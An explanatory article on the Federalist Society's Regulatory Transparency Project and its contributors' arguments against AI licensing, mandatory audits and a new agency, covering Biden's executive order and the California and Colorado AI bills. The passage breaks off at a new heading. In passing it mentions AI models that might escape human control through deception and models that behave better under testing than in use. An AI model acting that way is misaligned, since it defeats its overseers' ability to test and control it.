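# The Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project on AI Regulation

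## What is the Regulatory Transparency Project, and whose views does it publish?

The Regulatory Transparency Project (RTP) is an initiative of the Federalist Society, an American organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Since 2017 it has published papers, podcasts, videos and panel discussions about what government regulation costs and achieves. By 2019 it had begun to cover artificial intelligence, starting with deepfakes (synthetic video and audio of real people) and driverless cars. It later covered federal and state proposals to regulate AI itself.

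The Federalist Society grew out of a student symposium at Yale in 1982. Its *2022 Annual Report* describes its members as "conservatives and libertarians interested in the current state of the legal order". Its founding principles are that the state exists to preserve freedom, that the separation of powers is central to the Constitution, and that judges should say what the law is, not what it should be. By the time of its *2024 Annual Report*, it had student chapters at every accredited American law school and 125 chapters for practising lawyers. The public knows it mostly for its links to the selection of federal judges, but most of its daily work is debates and talks.

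### Origins and purpose

Adam White, then a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, described RTP's beginnings in the Washington Examiner's *The Federalist Society Convention* (2017). The project "began quietly in 2016", when the Society assembled groups of lawyers and scholars in fields including business competition, health care, financial services and intellectual property. Each group chose regulations it thought needed reform or repeal, debated the remedies and wrote a white paper. The first papers came out in the summer of 2017. White himself belonged to the energy and environment group and had co-written one of its papers.

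The project had a small staff. *The Federalist Paper* (2017), the Federalist Society's newsletter for members, lists a director, Devon Westhill, and one project coordinator. But that November the Society devoted its annual lawyers' convention, with nearly 3,000 guests, to "Administrative Agencies and the Regulatory State", a theme White tied directly to the new project.

The "administrative state", a phrase that recurs throughout RTP's material, means the federal agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that write and enforce rules under powers given to them by Congress. Lawyers in the Society's circle tend to object to it on constitutional as well as economic grounds. They believe in the separation of powers, and a single agency may write a rule, enforce it and judge alleged breaches of it. The name of RTP's podcast, *Fourth Branch*, refers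 to this complaint, as critics call the agencies a fourth branch of government alongside the three the Constitution provides for.

White wanted RTP to work on two problems. He saw one in old laws that had outlived their use, such as the Jones Act of 1920, which restricts shipping between American ports, and the other in very large modern rules, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 rule on which waters fall under federal control. AI fits neither category well. When RTP's contributors turned to it, there were few AI rules to repeal, and much of what they wrote and discussed concerned rules that had been proposed or might be.

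The Federalist Society and its Regulatory Transparency Project (RTP) have given different impressions of how neutral the project is meant to be. According to the Society's *What is the Regulatory Transparency Project?*, the page for a short introductory video, RTP promotes "a national conversation about the benefits and costs" of regulatory policies. In June 2026 the Society similarly called RTP an effort dedicated to "fostering discussion and a better understanding of regulatory policies". On the podcast host Podbean, however, RTP says it aims to bring attention to "the excesses of the administrative state", and adds that over-regulation all too often stifles innovation, opportunity and the American Dream.

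The Federalist Society's *Annual Report 2017* falls between the two versions. In it, the Society accepts that government must issue and enforce rules to protect health and safety, but dwells on how those rules can fail, hold back innovation and hurt vulnerable people. The word "excesses" assumes much of the conclusion that a promise to discuss benefits and costs leaves open. But even the Podbean text ends with the hope that the public will understand both benefits and costs, so the two versions don't entirely conflict. They suggest that the project starts from the belief that America regulates too much, then invites argument about particular cases.

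### How it works

Working groups are the core of RTP. It had about a dozen by the autumn of 2019, according to *Welcome to the New "Tech Roundup Podcast"*, a post on RTP's blog by Adam Thierer. Thierer, a technology policy writer, chaired the group on emerging technology. Another group covers cyber and privacy, and a third covers antitrust and consumer protection. Ashley Baker of the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, belongs to both.

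The groups publish white papers, which are their most formal work, and shorter pieces on the blog. The podcast takes its name, *Fourth Branch*, from an earlier video series and has three strands: Deep Dive for long analysis, Explainer for quick digests, and Tech Roundup on how regulators treat new technologies. RTP also holds webinars and live panels and often reissues the recordings as podcast episodes, so one event can appear two or three times in its lists. Its films include *Bitcoin Cowboys*, a short documentary about cryptocurrency law in Wyoming that premiered at the Society's 2022 convention.

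In its annual reports, the Society counted 175 RTP experts, more than 60 new podcast episodes, more than 40 live and virtual events and 2.3 million video views for 2022. For 2024 it counted over 185 experts, 27 podcasts, 28 videos and 23 live events. The event figures may not be comparable, but podcast output fell by more than half.

AI is one of many subjects RTP covers. In its 2024 report, the Society wrote that RTP "drove the debate" on regulatory approaches to AI, among other subjects. Yet on RTP's *Emerging Technology* page, which has a dated list of its work in the field, only one podcast title from 2024 mentions AI. The Society held its first conference on AI that year, but its Practice Groups, volunteer committees organised by area of law, ran it. Over the whole list, which runs from 2017 to August 2025, AI is one of the most frequent subjects, and most of the titles that mention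 it date from 2023 and 2025.

### Permission, precaution and preemption

Much of the AI material is about who should bear the burden of proof when a technology is new. *Permissionless innovation* is the principle that new technology should be allowed by default and harms addressed as they appear. Under the *precautionary principle*, the developer must show that a technology is safe before the public gets it.

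Under permissionless innovation, a company may release a chatbot that gives medical advice, and the courts and consumer protection agencies step in afterwards if the advice injures someone. Under the precautionary principle, the company must first satisfy a regulator. The first approach allows some injuries that a prior check would have caught, while the second can keep a useful product off the market. The second loss is harder to see because nobody can identify the patients the product would have helped. AI licensing, which requires government approval before a system is built or released, is a strong form of precaution. Many proposals, such as duties to test a system or disclose facts about it, fall between the two principles.

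*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt the states by setting a national standard, or it can bar them from acting while setting few or no federal rules.

This subject is awkward for people who distrust both Washington and heavy regulation, as Thierer's 2019 post shows. He favoured leaving room for state experiments, but was "a little uneasy" about a patchwork of conflicting state privacy laws, with California perhaps setting the rules for everyone. Federal action might fix that, but it might also bring "a host of burdensome new mandates", a point he attributed to an RTP paper by Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC. The same dilemma arose again with AI, on a larger scale.

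### The disclaimer, tested on AI

A notice below Thierer's post states that the Society and RTP "take no position on particular legal or public policy matters" and that opinions belong to their authors. Podcast pages carry nearly the same notice. The Society openly holds general principles, including limited government, but disclaims any institutional position on a particular bill, rule or case.

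RTP's papers on AI lean toward limited regulation. The main one, *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations* (2022), is by Chilson and Thierer, who both favour light regulation, and its title calls the expected rules an "onslaught". In the other, from 2021, Matthew Feeney argues that any law on deepfakes must be narrowly drawn to avoid unintended consequences. RTP's list of emerging technology papers includes none that argues for broader AI rules.

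The podcasts and panels are usually more mixed, but not always. In May 2023, after a Senate hearing on AI, RTP released *Tech Roundup Episode 18*, which covered licensing, testing requirements and the idea of a global AI regulator. The Federalist Society's description lists two speakers, Chilson and Thierer, who had written the paper together.

By 2025, people with quite different records were taking part in the project. The Federalist Society's *Tech Roundup Episode 25* covered whether each state should have its own approach to AI or let states like California and Texas lead. One guest was Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI. Another was Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required testing of advanced AI systems. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

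In August 2025 Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, joined a panel on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The other speakers were Chilson, Mario Loyola of the Heritage Foundation and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier had taken part in all of RTP's Tech Roundup episodes on AI that spring.

Satya Thallam works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and appeared with Chilson, Thierer and Frazier on a panel about AI policy in Trump's second term. The Federalist Society lists that panel without an RTP label, so it is better evidence about the Society than about the project. Thallam also has a background in the movement, having begun his career at the free-market Goldwater Institute and later worked on regulatory reform in the Senate.

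Critics were outnumbered on some panels, and a speaker's biography is only a rough guide to what they argued on the day. Still, the disclaimer is literally accurate. It would be wrong to write that "RTP opposes AI licensing", although its two most prominent AI authors do. But the disclaimer does not guarantee balance, and the papers present a much narrower range of opinion than the 2025 podcasts.

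The table gives a selection of the AI items, with the speakers or authors where they are known.

| Date | Item | Authors or speakers | RTP's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2019 | Podcast on deepfakes (Tech Roundup 1) | William Rinehart, Robert Chesney, Matthew Feeney | Yes |
| 1 March 2021 | Paper on deepfake laws | Matthew Feeney | Yes |
| 2 November 2022 | Paper on "algorithmic fairness" regulation | Neil Chilson, Adam Thierer | Yes |
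| 13 April 2023 | Keynote on AI and employment discrimination | Keith Sonderling, a federal employment commissioner | Yes |
| 26 May 2023 | Podcast on the future of AI regulation (Tech Roundup 18) | Neil Chilson, Adam Thierer | Yes |
| 7 November 2023 | Podcast on AI training and copyright (Tech Roundup 22) | Timothy B. Lee, Pamela Samuelson, Kristian Stout, Brent Skorup | Yes |
| 2024 | The Society's first AI conference | Jamil Jaffer and Michael Groen, among others | No, Practice Groups |
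| 18 March 2025 | Podcast on state approaches to AI (Tech Roundup 25) | Dean Ball, Sunny Gandhi, Kevin Frazier | Yes |
| 15 April 2025 | Podcast on White House AI policy (Tech Roundup 26) | Aram Gavoor, Kevin Frazier | Yes |
| 28 May 2025 | Podcast on a proposed moratorium on state AI laws (Tech Roundup 27) | Adam Thierer, Scott Babwah Brennen, Kevin Frazier | Yes |
| 12 August 2025 | Panel on the AI Action Plan | Neil Chilson, Mario Loyola, Asad Ramzanali, Kevin Frazier | Yes |
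| After January 2025 | Panel on AI policy in Trump's second term | Neil Chilson, Satya Thallam, Adam Thierer, Kevin Frazier | No RTP label |
| 6 March 2026 | Podcast on AI and age verification (Tech Roundup 30) | Graham Dufault, Clare Morell, Jennifer Huddleston, Kevin Frazier | In RTP's podcast series |

### Present status

Whether RTP still operates is unclear. In June 2026 the Society wrote in its list of projects that RTP "is" a nonprofit, nonpartisan effort. That same month, the page for the Federalist Society's *Explainer Episode 42*, an old episode on schools, had the same sentence with "was". By November the Society was again using "was", but the same page listed a discussion of a court ruling from September 2026.

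The change of tense may reflect a decision to wind the project down, though no announcement of a closure has surfaced. It may also be a by-product of a website overhaul, because over the summer the Society warned visitors that links might break and content might change. That warning appears on the Federalist Society's *Mike Davis* (2017), a speaker's biography page that the Society updated on 29 August 2026. The page's menu still listed RTP among current projects. New material under RTP's name is only weak evidence against a closure, since the Society could keep filing items under an old heading after the staff have moved on.

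RTP also has no obvious successor. The same August menu listed it alongside a new Structural Constitution Initiative, which held the Federalist Society's *Inaugural Legislative Branch Summit* (2026) on 20 May. The Society describes the initiative as a forum on the separation of powers and the division of authority between the federal government and the states. Those subjects overlap with RTP's, but they are fairly distant from the costs and benefits of individual regulations.

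AI programming continued into 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists the *Fourth Branch* podcast's episode on age verification in *Jennifer Huddleston and Kevin Frazier discuss the topic* (2026), dated 6 March. Frazier also recorded a review of 2025's AI law and policy for the podcast. Cato's notices for both episodes credit the podcast to the Federalist Society and don't mention RTP.

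## Why did its main AI authors oppose licensing, mandatory audits and a new agency?

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer believe that government should address AI's harms use by use, mostly after they appear and mostly under existing laws. They argue that licences, compulsory audits and an agency for all of AI would make developers ask permission first, which would slow progress and leave fewer small competitors. They made this case for RTP in November 2022 and again on the Federalist Society's blog in June 2023. Several academic studies raise similar doubts about whether licensing would work. The case for their alternative, voluntary audits backed by existing law, is weaker, and they wrote very little about catastrophic risk.

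### The 2022 paper on fairness rules

Chilson and Thierer published *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations* (2022) four weeks before the release of ChatGPT. It covers bias, privacy and social media, but not the general-purpose models that later dominated the debate.

The broadest bill on Chilson and Thierer's list, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have made larger companies assess the automated systems they use for important decisions about consumers. Companies would have had to file the assessments with the FTC and correct any serious harm they found. The bill would also have given the FTC a new Bureau of Technology. Other bills would have forced platforms to disclose how their algorithms work, or made them liable when those algorithms amplified extremist content. The FTC had also opened a rulemaking on commercial privacy, in which it asked whether to ban "any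 system that produces discrimination". Washington State was considering a ban on many government uses of algorithms, and the attorney general of the District of Columbia wanted businesses to report and correct bias. Chilson and Thierer also criticised conservative bills on social media.

They acknowledged that only 2% of the AI bills in a Stanford count of congressional proposals had become law, so the "onslaught" they described was a forecast. They objected to the direction the proposals were taking. Because an algorithm is any set of instructions for a computer, they argued, a loosely written rule on algorithms could reach nearly all software, and many of the proposals would treat that software as "guilty until proven innocent".

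Their most technical argument is that a government certificate issued before a machine-learning program is trained would not show how it will perform, because its behaviour comes from the data it learns from. Two lenders could train the same program on different loan records and end up with one system that treats applicants evenly and another that does not.

That is right about untrained code, but the Algorithmic Accountability Act applied to systems already in use, whose results a company can count. New York City's law on hiring software relies on such counts. It requires an audit that reports an "impact ratio" by sex and race, according to Guha, Lawrence and colleagues' Stanford study of four kinds of AI rule, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Federal employment regulators have long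 treated a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Instead of mandates, Chilson and Thierer wanted companies to commission audits voluntarily from consultants, law firms or professional bodies. If something went wrong, victims could sue for negligence or breach of contract, agencies could recall products, and anti-discrimination law would cover bias.

The last of these remedies has limits. A rejected job applicant who sues over a biased hiring tool must first show that it disadvantages a protected group. If the employer then gives a legitimate reason for using the tool, the applicant has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Guha and colleagues point out that this may mean proposing a better algorithm without the company's data or computing power, while the company protects its own system as a trade secret. A required audit shifts some of that burden to the employer, who has the information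 about the tool.

### Who would pay the European costs?

Chilson and Thierer used the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, as the example to avoid. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, a set of documented internal procedures. They said this would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 upfront and $71,400 a year to maintain. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body they quoted, warned that such investments would push small firms out of the market.

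The amounts are in euros, though the paper printed them as dollars. They come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues. Outside consultants wrote it for the European Commission, and according to the study's legal notice it reflects only their views, but Chilson and Thierer credited the estimate to the Commission "itself".

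More importantly, the full estimate applies only to some firms. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, explained this in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a rebuttal of another group that had used the same numbers. Only a firm with no quality system would pay the full amount, and its later products would cost less. The requirement applies only to providers of high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of AI systems. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%. The Act also classifies particular applications as high-risk, not whole industries. A start-up whose software decides school admissions would need a quality system, while one whose software plans the same schools' timetables would not.

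Commission staff had gone further a few weeks earlier, saying in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that most companies making AI already had such systems, so counting the cost would be "misleading". Ben Mueller, whose paper CEPS later rebutted, said in the same article that the debate depends on how much AI the law ends up treating as high-risk. The Commission concluded from its own test for small businesses that most of them would not be affected, according to a summary by Ireland's Department of Enterprise. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance itself later reported on research into how small providers could spread the costs, in search of "a more realistic estimation".

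The figure is therefore a reasonable warning for a small company that builds high-risk AI and starts from nothing, but a poor guide to what the Act costs a typical firm. The Act became law in 2024, and its duties apply in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

### One agency for every use

By the spring of 2023 the debate had moved from fairness to powerful models. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing them. Thierer and Chilson replied with *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). The title refers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before they are sold. The Federalist Society lists the piece as a blog post of 5 June, without an RTP label.

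They argued that Congress creates agencies to gather specialist knowledge. People who work on AI share some technical knowledge, but judging its risks in policing takes quite different expertise from judging them in music or gaming. Dozens of agencies already have the relevant expertise, as the FDA does in medical devices. An agency responsible for every use of AI, they argued, would have to duplicate the expertise of all of them and would become "a shadow legislator".

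Guha and colleagues also advise against a new super-agency, and their evidence somewhat supports the argument. The FDA had cleared more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022. But they also found that government has a severe shortage of technical staff and that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go to work there. Thierer and Chilson conceded that collecting technical experts in one place might have some advantage, and it could be considerable when government has so few of them.

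The expertise argument also works best when a system has a known use, which a general-purpose model lacks when its developer finishes training it. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is neither a medical device nor a vehicle, and no sector regulator is responsible for checking it before release. Mark and Scher, researchers at organisations concerned with AI risk, argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that agencies may regulate particular uses but that none has authority to restrict frontier models as such. Many licensing proposals are meant to fill this gap and would cover only a few models, so the objection to an agency for all AI does not refute them.

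Thierer and Chilson's other argument against a new agency was the risk of regulatory capture, since companies that help write the first rules can choose ones that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Thierer and Chilson noted that senators warmly received Altman's request for regulation. Guha and colleagues agree that licensing is especially prone to capture, and they cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to stricter licensing in health care. The barrier can be very high in drug approval, where one study they cite put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $985 million.

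The authors wrote that regulators of a single industry run the highest risk of capture, yet they wanted to send AI problems to agencies such as the FDA and the Department of Transportation, which have long relationships with the industries they oversee. The risk of capture is a good reason to design any regulator carefully, but it does not clearly favour existing agencies over a new one.

### Drug-style approval

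The comparison with medicines returned in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering having advanced models released only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. Chilson's newsletter published a reply, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, whose authors refer to the 2023 essay as their own.

They argue that regulatory delay can lead to deaths. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Experts they cite attribute thousands of deaths a year to delays with drugs of this kind. Officials take the blame when an approved drug injures people, but rarely when a delayed one would have saved them, so they err towards caution. The authors expect an AI regulator to do the same, causing losses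 across the whole economy. Large firms could pay for lawyers and wait, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers could not.

They also compare the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model often stays current. That comparison overstates the FDA's share of the delay, because the 10 to 15 years run from a drug's discovery to its registration. The FDA's median review of a standard application took 10.1 months in 2018, according to a count that Guha and colleagues cite. The point about speed still holds, because the trials that companies must run beforehand are part of the regulatory burden too, and even ten months would use up most of a model's useful life.

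In a draft on approval rules for frontier AI, Daniel Carpenter (2024), a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, wrote that libertarian critics, including Thierer and Chilson, "may have it right". In the fuller version, *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain why. Under what they call approval regulation, a company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the product may go ahead. This works for medicines because a drug is a fixed molecule, its trials are hard to hide, and doctors know which injuries to look for. For example, researchers have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability.

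Frontier models are poorly suited to licensing and audits. A customer can retrain a model after approval and change what it can do, so the regulator has to decide whether it is still the same product. Companies can keep their tests private, and a model may behave better under testing than in use. There is no well-established measure of catastrophic risk. Testers also tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Regulators did this before 2008, when their stress tests of financial institutions left out a severe enough fall in house prices.

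Unlike Chilson and Thierer, Carpenter and Ezell see these as obstacles that research and lighter rules might remove. In 1906 Congress gave the government power to pull bad medicines from sale, but it required review before sale only in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness only in 1962, as the science of clinical trials developed. Registering models and reporting incidents could play a similar part for AI. Very large training runs also need data centres, whose operators might be able to report them to a regulator. In medicine, approval exists alongside lawsuits and professional standards, so the availability of tort law is not by itself an argument against licensing.

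### Audits and voluntary testing

Thierer and Chilson thought in 2023 that Congress was more likely to require transparency than to create an agency. They doubted that transparency would help, because nutrition labels have had little effect on what people buy, and even the engineers who train a neural network often cannot explain its decisions. Audits are also partly subjective, since someone has to choose between values such as privacy and accuracy. Developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so an audit might be out of date before it was finished.

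Much of this is sound. Mathematicians have shown that some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and New York delayed enforcement of its hiring law twice amid confusion over what the audits required. The FDA has started to explore a partial solution to the problem of updates for medical devices. A manufacturer describes planned changes in its original application, and the approval then covers them. Guha and colleagues doubt that this would transfer easily to frontier models, which change less predictably.

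But the same difficulties affect the voluntary audits that Chilson and Thierer prefer, which have the further problem that the company chooses the auditor. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit. Guha and colleagues report that HireVue appears to have severely limited what the auditors examined, and that readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the results. Another vendor, Pymetrics, framed the questions its own auditors answered. In experiments with environmental inspections, auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from government funds rather than by the inspected company. Financial auditing in America became standardised only after regulators required it, following the crash of 1929.

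The 2026 essay moves a little towards government involvement. It accepts that government can support voluntary testing, develop standards and share information about threats, and it considers early access to powerful models reasonable for cybersecurity defenders. But it rejects a government veto over release. A voluntary scheme could catch a dangerous fault in a model whose developer wants to find it, but would do little about a developer who refuses to take part or releases the model despite the fault.

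### Speech and the limits of agency power

In 2023 Thierer and Chilson wrote only a few lines about the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They feared that officials would use mandatory audits to meddle in the politics of online platforms, and added that if code is speech, "then 'algorithms are speech' too". The 2026 essay extends the argument to licensing. It likens requiring approval for a tool that produces speech to a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow.

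Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive a free-speech challenge. They favour restrictions on dangerous models, but they concede that courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are less likely to qualify because they instruct a machine and communicate nothing to a reader. Licensing would still count as a restraint on speech, but of an administrative kind that courts accept if the law provides clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government justifies each refusal.

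Whether a mandatory test survived a First Amendment challenge would depend largely on what it tested for. If a regulator checked whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon, a court might treat the rule as a restriction on the content of speech and require the government to show that it was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court in 2010 upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. A test for political bias would be far less likely to be upheld. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or AI output is speech, so for now the claim that algorithms are speech is of little help in predicting how courts would rule.

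Licensing would also face limits on agencies' authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher conclude that no president could build a licensing system out of existing statutes, so Congress would have to pass a new law. Even then, White House review and public comment could add 210 to 240 days to the time needed to write an ordinary rule, unless Congress shortened the process.

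These rulings help Chilson and Thierer argue against an agency inventing its own licensing power. They also weaken the claim that existing agencies are enough, since those agencies now have less room to apply old statutes to new problems. The FTC has long experience of investigating companies and bringing cases, but Guha and colleagues judged that it also lacked the staff and technical capacity to run a full programme of AI audits. It is better placed to punish a deceptive claim about a chatbot than to find a dangerous capability before release.

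### Catastrophic risk

The 2023 essay mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, only once. Thierer and Chilson end a list of fears raised by senators and witnesses with "so-called existential risks", but do not say why they doubt them. They do propose that regulators give priority to high risks that nobody is addressing, which could include existential risk. The 2022 paper does not mention the subject. The 2026 essay acknowledges that AI has some dangerous uses and discusses cybersecurity, but not the loss of human control over AI.

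Their preferred remedies mostly apply after harm has occurred. A court can order compensation for a patient whom a chatbot misled, and a recall can prevent further injuries. Neither would help much after an engineered pandemic, and the company responsible could not pay for the damage. Carpenter and Ezell see the same weakness in their own proposal to learn from lighter rules, because the worst events may leave no chance to apply what was learned.

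Overreaction is also a real danger. Guha and colleagues recalled that in 2010 commentators feared amateurs would use synthetic biology to build viruses at home, but the predicted disasters did not follow. They thought it unclear how much the language models of 2023 added to what a would-be attacker could find in a library, and suggested that tighter control of laboratories and suppliers might do more good than licensing the models. This argument depends on what the models of that time could do, so it has to be checked again as models improve.

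## How did contributors respond to Biden's order, state AI laws and the proposed moratorium?

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer opposed President Biden's executive order on AI and the broad AI bills that California and Colorado passed in 2024. They wanted Congress to set a single national policy with light regulation, but they argued for this mostly outside RTP. RTP published a short article on state laws and several podcasts and panels, one of which included a leading supporter of California's bill. Congress has not passed a national law, and the main bills before it in late 2026 were much stricter than the policy Chilson and Thierer wanted.

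### Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it told federal agencies to write standards, reports and guidance on subjects from hiring to immigration. Its main demand on companies concerned "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception.

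A company developing such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans and how it protected the model from theft. It also had to share its test results, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times the usual outside estimates for GPT-4. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order did not create a licensing system, because companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

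Two critical posts appeared on the Federalist Society's blog within three weeks of Biden's order. Patricia Paoletta called the order "an ill-advised departure from light-touch regulation" in the title of a post that the Society's *Telecommunications & Electronic Media* page dates to 7 November. Elizabeth Dorminey's *Biden's EO on AI Regulation Could Birth Monopolists* followed on 17 November and lists the Society's Labor & Employment Law Practice Group, not RTP, as its sponsor.

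Dorminey made a version of the regulatory capture argument. She thought the technical parts of Biden's order bore "the fingerprints of industry insiders" and expected the established companies to benefit. She relied on Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had accused large companies of stirring up fear to win rules that would shut out open-source rivals. Her example was OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, which at first was open only to a small group. Stability AI then released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download free and which lacked DALL-E's guardrails, and it spread quickly.

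She named no provision in her post that would have hurt a small developer. The reporting duty would not have done so, because Stable Diffusion and every other open model of the time were far below the threshold. She also named Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as signatories of a March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Only Musk signed it. The other three signed a separate one-sentence warning about extinction that May, but they had not asked for a pause.

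Dorminey had better reason to worry about what might follow, because Commerce could change the threshold and the order required it to study the risks of openly released models. Commerce published that study in July 2024 and recommended no immediate restrictions.

Thierer objected to Biden's order on grounds of legal authority. In testimony on “White House Overreach on AI” at a House hearing in March 2024, he argued that Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to encourage production, to restrain it. He also thought the order's language on "algorithmic discrimination" and its encouragement of the FTC could lead to a new regulatory regime that Congress had never approved. He called some other provisions more reasonable and praised the steps on skilled immigration.

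The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies for studies of the industrial base, which gave the reporting duty in Biden's order some legal basis. But agencies had mostly used that power for occasional surveys, and regular reports on safety tests went further. No court settled whether the Act authorized them. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office.

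Thierer testified for the R Street Institute, where he is a senior fellow. Chilson (2024) testified at the same hearing for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, in a statement titled *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Neither spoke for the Regulatory Transparency Project, and no title on its list of emerging technology work mentions the order. The closest item is the Federalist Society's October 2024 panel *What Should the Next Administration Do About AI?*. Thierer moderated it, and the speakers were Chilson, the free-speech lawyer Ashkhen Kazaryan and Adam Kovacevich, who runs a centre-left technology industry group.

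### Repeal

Thierer had noted in his testimony that a later president could undo the order "with the stroke of a pen". Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that President Trump did so with another order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an AI action plan, according to the Federal Register (2025).

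The reporting duty ended, but much of the system for managing the government's own AI survived. On 3 April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memos, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The memos replaced Biden's guidance and put more weight on speed and on American products. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer and test "high-impact" systems before using them. For example, an agency would have to assess the likely effects of software before using it to help decide who receives a disability benefit.

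On 15 April, RTP released a podcast on White House AI policy, *Tech Roundup Episode 26*, in which Kevin Frazier talked to Aram Gavoor, an administrative law scholar at George Washington University who once worked in the White House office that reviews regulations. The published description does not name the memoranda, but it lists innovation and procurement among the subjects, which is consistent with a discussion of them.

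### California and Colorado

By then the states had become the main source of new AI law. That March, RTP's podcast on state AI laws, Tech Roundup 25, featured Sunny Gandhi, whose group had co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and Dean Ball, a prominent critic of the bill.

SB 1047 would have applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so a university that spent $5 million on a model would have been exempt. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required yearly outside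 audits and protected employees who reported dangers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost without considering where people used them, so it could miss a dangerous small model while covering a large one that only answered customer complaints. This resembles Chilson and Thierer's preference for regulating particular uses of AI, but Newsom did not share their general aversion to acting in advance, and said California could not wait for a catastrophe. He signed 18 other AI bills that same month, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*.

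No RTP item devoted to SB 1047 was found, but Chilson and Thierer discussed the bill in *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* (October 2024), which RTP lists among its articles and the R Street Institute also published. They complained that companies would have had to prepare reports and submissions before they began training models. They acknowledged that amendments had removed a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and reduced the risk of a pre-approval process, but they still expected the bill to overwhelm the industry with red tape.

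That was unlikely for most of the industry, given the thresholds. The bill could still have affected small firms indirectly, because many start-ups build their products on open models. The original developer would have stayed responsible for many modified copies of its model, which gave it a reason not to release the model openly.

Colorado's SB24-205 requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination in important decisions, including those on jobs, housing, loans and medical care. A landlord who used software to reject a tenant, for instance, would have to disclose that, explain the decision and offer an appeal. The law also requires regular impact assessments, with some exemptions for small businesses. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in May 2024, and Chilson and Thierer quoted his warning about "a complex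 compliance regime". Legislators have since postponed the law's start at least once, from February to June 2026.

Chilson and Thierer's alternative was a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. It would have each state set up an AI office and list both the AI systems its agencies use and the existing rules that affect AI. The office would then look for rules to remove and gaps to fill. Companies could also apply for a temporary exemption from a particular rule, limited to a certain number of users, so the state could find out whether the rule was needed. Utah already had a similar programme.

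This allows new regulation if a state finds a gap in existing law, so it is more moderate than a call to leave AI alone. But an inventory of existing law would not reveal a dangerous capability in a new model, which was the problem SB 1047 was meant to solve.

### Ten years without state AI laws

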